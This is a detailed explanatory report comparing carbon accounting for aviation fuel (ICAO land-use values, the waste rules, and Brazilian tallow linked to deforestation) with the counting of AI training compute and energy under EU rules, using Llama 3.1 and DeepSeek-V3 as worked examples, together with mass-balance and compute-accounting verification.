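Almost half of palm fuel's lifecycle emissions come from induced land-use change. Suppose a refinery buys palm oil that used to go into margarine. The margarine maker has to buy other oil, the price of vegetable oil goes up, and a farmer in another country ploughs grassland to plant more oil crops. No one in the fuel's supply chain cleared any land, so an auditor could visit every site in the chain without finding evidence of the change.

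ICAO therefore relies on economic models, and it uses two. GTAP-BIO, from Purdue University, covers the whole world economy. GLOBIOM, from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, covers farming, forestry and bioenergy in more detail. Modellers run each one with and without a set amount of extra fuel production in 2035, and compare where crops, pasture and forest end up. For palm oil, the extra amount was 52 petajoules of jet fuel, plus 156 petajoules of road fuel that the same refineries would make. They then turn the change in land into emissions and spread these over the fuel:

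land-use value = total emissions / (25 years × energy produced per year)

The 25-year period is a compromise between the 20 years usually used in European studies and the 30 usually used in American ones. When a farmer burns a forest, the carbon goes into the air at once, and spreading it over 20 years instead of 25 makes each megajoule's share a quarter larger. ICAO describes the choice of period as usually a decision for policy-makers.

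The two models agreed closely on maize and sugar crops but differed on some vegetable oils, because they make different assumptions about how livestock farming and demand for oil would respond. The table shows the results behind the earlier defaults, in grams per megajoule.

| Crop | GTAP-BIO | GLOBIOM | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapeseed, EU | 20.7 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Palm oil, Malaysia and Indonesia | 34.6 | 60.2 | 39.1 |
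| Soybean oil, Brazil | 22.5 | 117.9 | 27.0 |

The rapeseed default is the mid-point of the two models' results. For palm and soy, where the results were far apart, the default is only 4.5 grams above the lower one. Brazilian soy fuel has higher emissions than kerosene from land-use change alone, by GLOBIOM's estimate. If ICAO had used the mid-point for palm as well, the land-use value would have been 47.4 grams, and palm fuel with methane capture would have saved 5%, too little to qualify for CORSIA. With the default of 39.1 grams, it saved 14%, so the rule for combining the models determined whether the fuel met the required saving.

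The modelling teams narrowed some gaps by agreeing on data. The GLOBIOM team had assumed that a hectare of drained peatland under palm releases 60.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. After reviewing where plantations had been expanding, it lowered this to 38.1 tonnes, the same figure as in GTAP-BIO. ICAO updated the land-use values again in 2025, lowering the value for palm to 36.6.

This much uncertainty is a good argument for having the regulator fix the number. If producers could commission their own estimates, they would choose the more favourable model. A fixed value is at least the same for everyone, and the auditor only has to confirm the crop and region and look it up. Auditors can also check some related facts. If growers converted their land after 1 January 2008, the emissions from that conversion replace the default whenever they are higher. The value drops to zero for growers who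 can show that they avoided displacing other crops, for example by raising yields or planting unused land.

The EU leaves the land-use estimate out of a fuel's gram count and deals with the risk through separate rules. The Renewable Energy Directive limits how much fuel from food and feed crops member states may count towards their targets, and ReFuelEU does not count such fuel towards the aviation quota. Palm fuel looks far better without the land-use value. CORSIA's core value of 37.4 grams would be a 60% saving against the EU baseline. Readers therefore need to know the crop rules to interpret an EU emissions value.

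### Why waste starts at zero

Used cooking oil has no land-use value and no emissions from stage 1 because ICAO classifies it as waste. The classification depends on whether the material is worth much and whether people produce more of it when its price rises (*elastic* supply) or not (*inelastic* supply).

In ICAO's scheme, main products and co-products have significant value and elastic supply. By-products have some value, residues little and wastes none, and the supply of all three is inelastic. ICAO's list classes used cooking oil as a waste, straw as a residue and beef tallow as a by-product. For these three groups, the emissions count starts at zero when the material is collected.

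A restaurant fries food because customers order it, and it would fry the same amount if nobody wanted the used oil. The emissions from growing the oilseeds therefore belong to the meal. Attributing them to the fuel as well would count them twice and discourage a sensible use of waste the restaurant has to dispose of anyway. It would also force auditors to trace thousands of restaurants' oil purchases back to farms.

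The weak point is the assumption that a material's supply doesn't respond to its price. That may have been true when the material was nearly worthless, but fuel mandates raise the price, and the old classification stands until ICAO changes it. ICAO says it may revise its list of by-products if strong scientific evidence points to significant indirect effects. A material that barely qualifies for the exemption also carries none of the emissions from its production, while one that narrowly fails carries a full share. Labelling vegetable oil as "used" lowers its counted emissions by about 60 grams per megajoule, which gives sellers a strong motive to mislabel fresh oil.

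ICAO sets extra conditions for fuel made from the exhaust gas of factories that burn fossil fuels. Producers may leave out the carbon dioxide from burning this fuel only if the gas would otherwise have gone into the air and the factory still reports the emissions as its own. ICAO warns that this reasoning may not hold after 2035, when other sectors are supposed to have cut their emissions. ICAO sets no such conditions for animal fats. The method assigns the emissions from cattle to the beef, and nobody has to show that a beef producer has accounted for them.

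### Brazilian beef fat

Two investigations have traced the fat to stages of the supply chain before the point where the count begins. In September 2025, Teixeira, Andreoni and Lampert of Reuters reported on Diamond Green Diesel, a joint venture of the rendering company Darling Ingredients and the oil refiner Valero. Its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, which ISCC certified for CORSIA, makes jet fuel and diesel from tallow and other fats.

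The reporters used court documents, trade data, government cattle-tracking records and interviews, including some with truck drivers. They found that at least two Brazilian rendering plants that had supplied the refinery since 2023 got some of their fat from slaughterhouses that bought cattle from illegally cleared ranches in the Amazon. At least five of one plant's suppliers failed an audit by federal prosecutors in May 2025 because of 20,000 cattle from illegally deforested areas. In one case, according to tracking data, cattle moved from a ranch under an environmental embargo to a ranch with a clean record, and from there to slaughter. The owner's lawyer said no animals were sold from the embargoed part of the ranch.

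In April 2026, Hofmeister, Potter and colleagues reported on a third rendering plant, Pacífico, in *UK 'green' jet fuel imports linked to illegal Amazon deforestation*, published by Greenpeace's journalism site, Unearthed. Pacífico sent the refinery 15,000 tonnes of tallow between 2023 and 2025. A 2022 court document lists the slaughterhouse company Distriboi as Pacífico's largest supplier. Prosecutors in the state of Rondônia have named Distriboi in 31 lawsuits over land-grabbing and deforestation in a forest reserve. Courts have ruled against it in at least three, though it can still appeal. Distriboi denied wrongdoing in one of the cases, and its lawyers said higher courts were reviewing the matters. Darling said Pacífico buys nothing from one of Distriboi's two slaughterhouses in the state, but did not answer a question about the other.

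The link to deforestation is well documented for the slaughterhouses but much less so for the fuel. Reuters could not determine how much of the refinery's tallow came from cleared land, and the document connecting Pacífico with Distriboi predates the shipments. Nobody has traced a batch of jet fuel to a particular ranch, and Hofmeister and colleagues say there is no suggestion that the companies knew of deforestation on the farms.

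The evidence about the audit is firmer because ISCC itself described the audit. CORSIA bars fuel made from biomass grown on land deforested after 2008, but ISCC told Reuters that it had not investigated the refinery's supply chain because tallow counts as a by-product under CORSIA. For fuel sold in Britain, where the government classifies this tallow as waste, ISCC's audits start at the rendering plant. ISCC told Hofmeister and colleagues that it applies the definitions in the legislation, and that these rest on the principle that nobody runs a livestock farm or slaughterhouse mainly to produce tallow.

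This defence is partly convincing. Supporters of tallow fuel cited by Reuters say tallow brings in less than 3% of what a slaughterhouse earns from an animal. If the price of tallow doubled, the animal would be worth about 3% more, which would give ranchers little reason to clear forest. Three experts who helped design CORSIA told Reuters that the programme relies on this assumption. Wouter Dewulf, an aviation economist at the University of Antwerp, told Unearthed that someone should assess how large the problem is, and that SAF is the best alternative for now.

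Critics answer that the profit margin is what matters. All cattle by-products together, including tallow, made up 12% of Brazilian meatpackers' revenue in 2020, and the news organisation Repórter Brasil found that this income often determines whether they make a profit or a loss. Demand is also growing quickly, with American imports of Brazilian tallow rising from under 10,000 tonnes in 2021 to almost 400,000 in 2025. A campaigner at Transport & Environment, an environmental group, argued that by-products may have to be assigned a share of the damage as their value approaches that of the main product. Neither investigation measured whether demand for tallow has led ranchers to keep more cattle, so the central assumption remains untested.

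The audit could mislead even if the assumption is correct. A buyer who hears that a fuel is certified sustainable will probably think someone checked for deforestation. In this chain, every auditor could have worked accurately, and the renderer, the refinery and the airline could all have complied, without anyone looking at a ranch. More frequent visits or stricter auditors would not have changed that, because the ranches lie outside the boundary. An accurate, audited electricity meter could mislead in the same way if it covered only some of the machines a developer used.

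Regulators could fix much of this without giving up the waste rule, because whether tallow should carry a share of the cattle's emissions is a separate question from whether its origin should be legal. ICAO could keep counting emissions as zero up to the slaughterhouse and still require evidence about the land. Darling says it is starting to require its suppliers to attest that their material is deforestation-free. But a slaughterhouse can honestly sign such a statement about the last ranch an animal came from while knowing nothing about the one before it.

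## How are a model's training compute and energy calculated, and what is left out?

Developers can calculate training compute from the model's design or from chip use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow both methods, and their annex, which PPC Land reproduces, gives a formula for each. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good worked example because Meta published nearly all the inputs to both formulas.

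### Counting from the model

A language model learns from text that software has cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Training handles each token in two steps. In the forward pass the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

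C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is also the total that Meta reports.

The formula leaves out *attention*, the step that compares each token with earlier tokens in the sequence. Attention takes roughly 6 × layers × sequence length × width operations per token, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At the sequence length of 8,192 tokens Meta used for most of the training, attention adds about 4% to the formula's total. At 131,072 tokens, the longest Meta used, it adds about 67%. Meta trained on long sequences only near the end, with about 800 billion tokens.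 It describes this stage as coming after the 15.6 trillion tokens. If the 800 billion are not included in that figure, counting them raises the formula's total by another 5%.

A much bigger error is possible with *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the 37 billion active parameters, but 6.0 × 10^25 with all 671 billion, which is 18 times as much and enough to cross the EU's threshold.

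The smaller figure is correct because parameters that aren't used for a token add no operations. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this convention when it compares open models. The Commission's annex defines P as the *total* number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Developers of other models have to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

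### Counting from the chips

The second formula needs no knowledge of the model:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is a chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

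The model card on the page for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, which also covers the larger versions, gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the 405B model. The Commission's annex uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for this chip. At full speed, the chips could have done

(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

To get from there to 3.8 × 10^25, utilisation has to be about 35%. Meta reports 38% to 43%, but the figures are consistent once lost time is included. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, the speed Meta measured for the main configuration of 16,384 chips, the 15.6 trillion tokens take 26.3 million chip-hours. But Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, most of them from faulty hardware, and says only that more than 90% of the elapsed time was productive. If 10% was lost, the total rises to 29.3 million chip-hours. The long sequences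 would add about 1.4 million, for a total of 30.7 million, which is very close to the model card's figure.

Some of that closeness is luck, since "more than 90%" is a minimum and the card does not break down the hours by stage. Still, Meta's numbers pass the sort of reconciliation an auditor would do.

Utilisation is the easiest input to get wrong. The annex calls it the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" and does not define it further. In common monitoring software, the same word means the share of time a chip is busy with any task. That share can be close to 100% while the arithmetic runs at 40% of peak speed, so a developer who copied the number from a dashboard could report two and a half times the true compute. Peak speed is also easy to get wrong, because chips do arithmetic faster with less precise numbers. The Commission wants all operations counted equally whatever their precision,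 so a developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic has to use the chip's 8-bit speed for H and the matching utilisation for U.

### What agreement between the two methods is worth

Agreement between the formulas is weaker evidence than it seems, because engineers usually work out utilisation from the model. They calculate how many operations the training needed, using a formula like the first one, and divide by the number the chips could have done at full speed. Multiplying the chips' capacity by that utilisation then returns the first formula's answer, so if the developer miscounted its tokens, both formulas give the same wrong total.

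The chip-hours are separate evidence, and they set an upper limit on the total. In 30.84 million hours, Meta could not have done more than 1.1 × 10^26 operations at the 16-bit precision it used. The chip-hours also allow a rough plausibility check. If Meta had reported half as many tokens, the implied utilisation would have been 17%, and an auditor would have wanted to know why an experienced team used so little of its chips' capacity. There could be an honest explanation, so the check can give an auditor reason to ask questions but can't prove that a report is false. Neither method can detect a whole stage of training that a developer omits from both the tokens and the hours.

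The ceiling settles which parameter count to use for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. If the two have the same peak speed, the chips could have done at most 9.9 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 8-bit, so the figure of 6.0 × 10^25 is impossible. In an outside check, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, within about a tenth of what DeepSeek reported. But the prediction relies on DeepSeek's description of the design, so it shows that the published numbers are consistent with each other but can't confirm the records behind them.

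Disagreement between the two methods can be more useful. The Commission's annex estimates the compute of eight unnamed small models, using one method for each. For "Model H", which has a billion parameters, it takes 370,000 H100 hours, assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the first formula, that total would require 108 trillion training tokens, three times the highest count for any other model on the list. *UberWeb* lists Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a model of the same size, at 9 trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of Model H's compute. Either Model H's chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or they did a lot of work that the first formula doesn't cover, such as running a larger model to teach the small one. An authority that asked for both sets of inputs would notice the gap.

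### Operations that chips perform twice

Chips often perform more operations than the model needs. The forward pass produces intermediate results that the backward pass uses later. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, describes this as using more computation to save memory.

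*Gradient Checkpointing and Activation Recomputation* explains that if the forward pass takes one unit of compute and the backward pass two, repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from three units to four. The chips then perform about 1.33 × 10^25 operations to train a model that needs 10^25. Repeating only selected steps adds less. Meta avoided this repetition for Llama's 8,192-token sequences by freeing memory in other ways, which is one reason its figures are so easy to reconcile.

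Both the Commission and the Forum exclude the repeated operations from training compute because they save memory and do not make the model more capable. This makes sense for a legal threshold meant to identify capable models, but it complicates checks based on hardware measurements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes *compute accounting*, in which a verifier checks that a data centre's declared uses add up to the total computation its chips should have done, estimated from instruments such as power meters. A power meter registers all four units, including the repeated one. If the verifier accepts a claim of full recalculation without testing it, a quarter of the operations go unexamined, enough for a secret training run a third the size of the declared one. Baker and colleagues say more research is needed on estimating the best utilisation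 a given workload can achieve.

### What the Commission counts

"Training compute" has two meanings in the Commission's annex. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it covers only the computation that directly changes the parameters. To determine whether a model has systemic risk, the developer must count cumulative compute, which is broader. A model can therefore have two correct figures, and a reader has to know which one a form contains.

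The cumulative figure generally covers all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate *synthetic data*, which is training material written by a model, unless the data is publicly accessible. Discarded data also counts, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. When a developer builds a model by combining the parameters of several others, it must count the training of each.

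The annex then lists what developers may leave out, and adds that the list may change:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and attacks by testers
- research that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans", including failed experiments with synthetic data
- training a parent model whose abilities the developer passes on to the new one
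- training helper models, such as those that score answers
- recalculation to save memory

The provider must give an estimate that is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and must document its assumptions and uncertainties. Fuel auditors, by comparison, treat an error of 5% as material. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP meets the 30% standard if the true figure is between 5.6 and 10.4 × 10^24, so it could honestly report a number below the threshold for a model above it.

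One doubtful assumption can account for the entire 30% margin of error. The annex assumes 50% utilisation for Model H. If the chips had run at 35%, like Llama's, the true compute would have been 30% below the estimate. The Commission allows this wide margin because developers sometimes have to estimate compute before training ends, but the annex does not require a more precise figure afterwards.

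### Failed runs and experiments

DeepSeek's cost figure attracted attention far beyond the industry because it was so low. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the 2.788 million hours come to $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", so readers who took it as the full cost of developing the model were mistaken. (An ablation experiment changes or removes one part of a design to see what difference it makes.) DeepSeek did not say how large the exclusion was.

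Some research uses little compute compared with the main run. To choose Llama's size, Meta trained many trial models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each. Even a hundred trials at the top of this range would add less than 3% to the final model's compute. The compute used in other experiments is harder to estimate. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, puts the cost of training the largest one at $2.75 million, assuming the same hourly price as DeepSeek's. That figure mostly covers a single run with the best recipe. In *post-training*, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, the team had to run multiple experiments to find good settings for each model. Olmo's developers call these extra costs significant and say that reports of pretraining hours alone miss them.

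Under the Commission's rules, whether an experiment counts toward a model's training compute can depend on what the developer later does with it. Meta trained versions of Llama on different data and with different settings, then averaged their parameters. The averaged versions count because their parameters went into the model, but a version trained in the same week and then discarded does not, even if Meta learned something from it. An auditor would need records showing whether each run's parameters went into the final model.

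The phrase "lessons learnt by humans" already fits some AI research poorly. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a small biology project in which AI agents did much of the research under human direction, using 75.1 billion tokens of DeepSeek's models at a cost of about $3,300 out of a total of $7,703. When an agent learns from a failed experiment and designs the next one, no human may have learnt anything, and a literal reading of the exclusion would not cover the failed experiment. Leading AI companies now have AI do a growing share of their research, so the Commission will have to decide whether the exclusion covers only lessons learnt by people.

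### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Generating an answer uses only forward passes, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token. In the Commission's example of 100 samples, if each sample has the same length, generating all 100 takes 200 units of compute and training on the best 10 takes 60. The formula 6 × P × D counts only the 60 units used for training.

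Meta did something similar with Llama. For each prompt, it usually had the model produce 10 to 30 answers and used a second model to select the best, repeating this over six rounds of post-training. Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP covers only pretraining.

The omission hardly mattered for DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, when post-training took 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. A year later, Olmo's developers described the post-training share as "non-trivial", though pretraining still took most of the hours. The more a developer relies on reinforcement learning, the less useful a figure based on 6 × P × D is to a regulator. The Commission's general rule seems to count the compute used to generate answers during this training. The annex excludes *training* the model that scores those answers but doesn't mention *running* it, which could take considerable compute if the model is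 large.

### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) calls the reported cost of V3 misleadingly low because it leaves out R1's training. The Commission's rules exclude R1's training from V3's total, but they include the compute used to generate the examples from R1, unless DeepSeek made those examples public. DeepSeek's cost table doesn't list that compute separately, so a reader can't tell whether the 5,000 post-training hours include it.

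Meta likewise used the 405B model to improve its smaller ones. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, took 1.46 million chip-hours to train by Meta's count, less than a twentieth of the hours used to train the 405B model.

This exclusion works like ICAO's treatment of beef fat, which starts with zero emissions because the cattle's emissions are assigned to the beef. The parent model's compute is likewise assigned to the parent, and counting it again for every descendant would inflate the totals. But this works only if someone reports the parent's compute. ICAO requires such a report for fuel made from factory exhaust gas, while the Commission sets no such condition. A company could therefore train a very large model, never release it, and sell only smaller models trained on its outputs, and the large model's compute might never be reported.

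### Narrow and broad counts

The Frontier Model Forum wants a narrow count that leaves out discarded versions of a model, because the information in them is not explicitly part of the final one. It would also accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Casper and colleagues want developers to count everything a project used, including recalculation and abandoned branches. Otherwise, they argue, developers will move work into exempt activities. They would still exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, as well as open resources that a developer gets free from others, unless the developer itself released them shortly before.

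| Activity | Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation to save memory | Out | Out | In |
| Discarded versions | Out, if they yielded only lessons for people | Out | In |
| Private synthetic data | In | No rule | In |
| Developer's own parent model | Out | No rule | In |
| Safety testing | Out | No rule | Out |
| Training to refuse criminal requests | In | No rule | Out |

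The Forum is right that a failed run does not make the released model more capable, so a narrow count suits a threshold used as a proxy for capability. But a failed run still uses electricity, so a report on resources has to include it. Casper and colleagues' warning about gaming applies to both kinds of report. Their proposal for an itemised, auditable account would help with all of this, because readers could add up the lines they need. Developers may well object that such an account would reveal how they do research. Casper and colleagues also admit that it would leave some grey areas, since a company's research projects overlap and one experiment can benefit several models.

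### From chip-hours to electricity

Meta's model card lists a power draw of 700 watts for each H100. Multiplying this by the chip-hours gives

30.84 × 10^6 hours × 700 W ≈ 21.6 GWh

for training the 405B model. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours. The total could be wrong in either direction. It is too high for the chips themselves if they drew less than their rated maximum, as chips do when they wait for data or for one another. Meta saw the power demand of the entire data centre swing by tens of megawatts when thousands of chips paused or resumed together. But the total is too low for the data centre, because chips cannot run without servers, network equipment and cooling.

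Meta says that it adjusted the power figure for "power usage efficiency", which normally means adding the electricity for cooling and for losses in the power supply. Yet 700 watts is exactly the chip's rated maximum. The emissions figure does not resolve this. Meta estimates 8,930 tonnes of CO2-equivalent from the local grids, or about 0.41 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of chip electricity. That fits either a fairly dirty grid with no adjustment or a cleaner one with some. (Meta also gives a second emissions figure of zero, on the ground that it buys enough renewable energy to match its use.)

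In 2024, the Hugging Face user mrchrisadams asked Meta about its method in *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, because the paper linked from the model card appeared to be about Google. The user also quoted Meta's paper on the previous generation, Llama 2, in which Meta says its estimate left out network links, the rest of the server, cooling and the manufacture of the hardware.

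To see how much the boundary can matter, suppose the rest of the servers and the network use half as much electricity as the chips, cooling and power losses add 10% to that, and spare machines add another 5%. These percentages are invented.

| What the total includes | Electricity |
|---|---|
| Chips at their rated maximum | 21.6 GWh |
| Whole servers and network | 32.4 GWh |
| Cooling and power losses | 35.6 GWh |
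| Idle spare machines | 37.4 GWh |

All four totals describe the same training run. Google found an even larger effect in its 2025 study of the electricity used to answer a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant. Counting the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling more than doubled the figure for the active chips alone.

An energy report needs a rule for counting idle machines. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 chips, of which Llama used at most 16,000 at a time. If the others were doing different work, their electricity counts toward that work. If Meta kept some of them free to replace broken ones, their electricity counts toward training Llama. The biology project with the AI agents had a similar choice and counted only the time its chips were in use, not the time it held the machine idle. The project also had no central log for some early jobs or for its warm-up period. Estimating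 the early jobs would have added about 6% to its 2,020 chip-hours. Its developers disclosed all this, but an auditor who relied on the logs alone would not have found the missing hours.

### Why compute is a poor guide to energy

When a developer uses the AI Act's option to estimate energy from computational resources, the result depends on which resources it starts from. Chip-hours give 21.6 GWh for Llama. If Meta had instead divided the 3.8 × 10^25 operations by the H100's best performance per watt, it would have got 7.5 GWh, because that calculation assumes the chips ran at full speed throughout.

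The legal compute figure may exclude recalculation, failed experiments, safety tests and the training of parent and helper models, but all of these use electricity. An energy estimate based on that figure leaves out the electricity used for any excluded work. Chip-hours from the job scheduler, for every job connected with the model, are a better starting point.

### Manufacture and later use

ICAO leaves the emissions from building a refinery out of a fuel's total. Making AI chips and servers also causes emissions, which Mistral, a French developer, included in a 2025 lifecycle study of one of its models. To assign a share of these manufacturing emissions to a single training run, someone has to assume how many hours a chip will work before its owner scraps it.

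The study also covered people's use of the model after training. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so answering users has taken as much compute as training once

2 × P × T = 6 × P × D, or T = 3 × D

where T is the number of tokens the model has processed for users. For Llama 3.1 405B that is about 47 trillion tokens. A popular model may pass this point and a neglected one never will, so the training figure could be most of a model's lifetime electricity or a small part of it.

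To give one figure per prompt, a company has to spread the training energy over all the prompts it expects the model to answer. Training energy of 21.6 GWh comes to about 2.2 watt-hours per prompt over 10 billion prompts, but only 0.2 over 100 billion. A company that chooses its own forecast can therefore make the training share almost as small as it likes. ICAO avoids this problem with cleared land by requiring everyone to spread the emissions over the same 25-year period.

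### Which items could take default values?

Official default values work best for quantities that differ little between companies or that a company can't observe. A chip's peak speed is a good candidate, and the Commission already uses a single figure for the H100. The emissions from making a chip are another, because they come from factories the developer doesn't own or inspect.

Utilisation and the electricity for servers and cooling vary more. A regulator could set defaults for them and let developers use their own measurements instead. Like fuel producers, AI developers near a threshold would then report whichever figure was lower, so the default should be high. With a default of 50% utilisation, Llama's chip-hours would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 45% more than Meta reported, and Meta would have had good reason to produce its logs. The regulator would also have to update the defaults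 often, because one based on the H100 is a poor guide to later chips. An outdated default could do harm if developers were still allowed to use it, as fuel producers are with ICAO's old value for tallow.

The number of chip-hours, the number of tokens and the list of runs that belong to a model can only come from the developer's records, because they vary too much between developers for a table to supply them. The Commission's examples include a model with 600 million parameters that took more compute than one with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

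## Can mass-balance accounting be applied to computing and electricity?

Certified and uncertified oil often share a tank, and nobody can tell them apart afterwards, so fuel auditors use the company's own records to compare what went into the tank with what the company sold. Anyone who checks a developer's chip-hours also depends on the developer's records. Policy researchers have proposed similar bookkeeping for AI chips, and companies use a looser kind to claim renewable electricity.

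### Ways of tracking certified fuel

A *chain of custody* is the documented trail that links a fuel, and any claims about it, to its origin. Companies can keep one in several ways:

| System | What a company may mix | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Nothing from another place of origin | Fuel from one known origin |
| Segregation | Certified batches with one another | Certified fuel from several origins |
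| Mass balance | Certified and uncertified batches | Part of the mixture, with papers for certified fuel |
| Book and claim | Anything | A certificate, without the fuel |

Keeping certified fuel separate requires separate tanks all the way to the aircraft. Norazmi and Schneider note in *Global Landscape of SAF Accounting Methodology and Registry Systems* that airports typically store SAF and fossil fuel together. IATA's *Glossary* describes mass balance as the most common system for SAF and book and claim as emerging.

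A company may switch to a looser tracking system but not back to a stricter one. For example, RSB forbids companies to track fuel as segregated once anyone earlier in the chain has used mass balance. A standard from ISO (2026), the international standards body, now sets mass-balance rules for any material or product, not just fuel, and iTeh Standards' *Chain of custody* describes a companion standard for book and claim.

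### A depot's ledger for one quarter

Consider a depot that buys used cooking oil, filters out water and crumbs, and keeps the clean oil in one tank. Some deliveries come from certified collectors and some do not. Its books from January to March might look like this, in tonnes (the figures are invented):

| | Certified | Other | Whole tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
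| Loss in filtering (5%) | −50 | −25 | −75 |
| Sales | −1,000 | −500 | −1,500 |
| Closing stock | 150 | 75 | 225 |

The conversion factor here is 95%. RSB requires companies to calculate it from what they actually produced. Each site must have its own ledger, and two companies that share a site must each keep one. Most companies must balance their ledgers every three months, while producers of crops and wood have twelve months. ISCC's EU rules also set a three-month period for each location, according to GUTcert's *ISCC-EU certification requirements* (2024), an audit firm's summary.

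All customers receive the same mixture, two-thirds of it certified. The depot can choose which certified batch's papers each customer gets, but it can't combine one batch's low emissions value with another batch's country of origin. If it doesn't track each batch's emissions separately, it must apply the highest value to all of them. In RSB's example, 1,000 litres at 40 grams per megajoule and 1,000 litres at 50 become 2,000 litres at 50.

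Suppose the depot instead sells 1,200 tonnes as certified and 300 as ordinary oil. The tank still holds 225 tonnes on 31 March, so an inspector who measured it would find nothing wrong. But the certified column comes to 200 + 950 − 1,200 = −50. The depot has sold 50 tonnes more certified oil than it had, which is exactly the weight of the water and crumbs it filtered out of the certified deliveries.

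RSB allows a temporary shortfall in some cases. A company that uses fixed accounting periods can sell certified oil in January and buy it in March, as long as its books balance by the end of the quarter. A company that chooses continuous accounting must never let its balance fall below zero.

RSB is stricter about surpluses. If the depot sells 1,000 tonnes as certified and the remaining 725 tonnes as ordinary oil, its books show 150 tonnes of unsold certified oil, but its tank is empty. A company may carry a surplus forward only if it has that much oil in stock, so the depot loses the 150-tonne credit. Otherwise it could buy uncertified oil in April and sell it with certification left over from January, which would amount to book and claim.

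None of this detects a delivery that is falsely described. If 200 of the 1,000 certified tonnes were fresh palm oil documented as used oil, every figure in the table could stay the same. The weighbridge recorded real tonnes, the collector had a valid certificate, and the depot sold no more than it received. The refinery then enters the depot's oil as certified, and its ledger balances too.

The filtering loss might in principle expose the fraud, because fresh oil contains hardly any water or crumbs. The depot would lose about 65 tonnes instead of 75. That difference is less than 1% of the quarter's deliveries, and an auditor could easily attribute it to kitchens supplying cleaner oil.

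A laboratory test can check the records of refineries that process plant oils together with crude. Living plants contain a radioactive form of carbon that decayed in crude oil long ago, so testing the finished fuel shows how much of it came from plants. RSB requires this test at least every four months from refineries that calculate the share in some other way. Different calculations can give very different shares. In one of RSB's examples, 100 tonnes of biomass is mixed with 900 tonnes of fossil material that holds four times as much energy per kilogram. The biomass is 10% of the input by mass but only 2.7% by energy. The carbon test cannot distinguish used cooking oil from fresh, since both come from recent plants.

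### Compute accounting

Compute accounting, as Baker and colleagues describe it, is a ledger for AI chips that a verifier already knows about. The verifier subtracts the chips' confirmed uses from their total compute. If almost nothing is left over, the chips cannot also have run a large secret job.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a procedure in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips did and lets a verifier check it. The operator then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation to have occurred.

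Both works are mainly about rival governments checking each other's compliance with limits on AI, so they assume a cheater with a state's resources. Scher and Thiergart say that the methods could also serve domestic regulation, and that physical access, such as letting inspectors count chips and install cameras, can often substitute for technology that nobody has built yet. A national regulator could probably get such access more easily than a foreign government.

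Baker and colleagues compare several inputs to AI and give reasons for counting chip use. High-end AI chips take up a lot of space, which makes them hard to hide, and they have few other uses, so a verifier can leave most other activities alone. Training data takes up hardly any space, so it is easier to hide. Electricity needs large equipment, but it has so many uses that a verifier tracking it would have to look into a lot of unrelated business.

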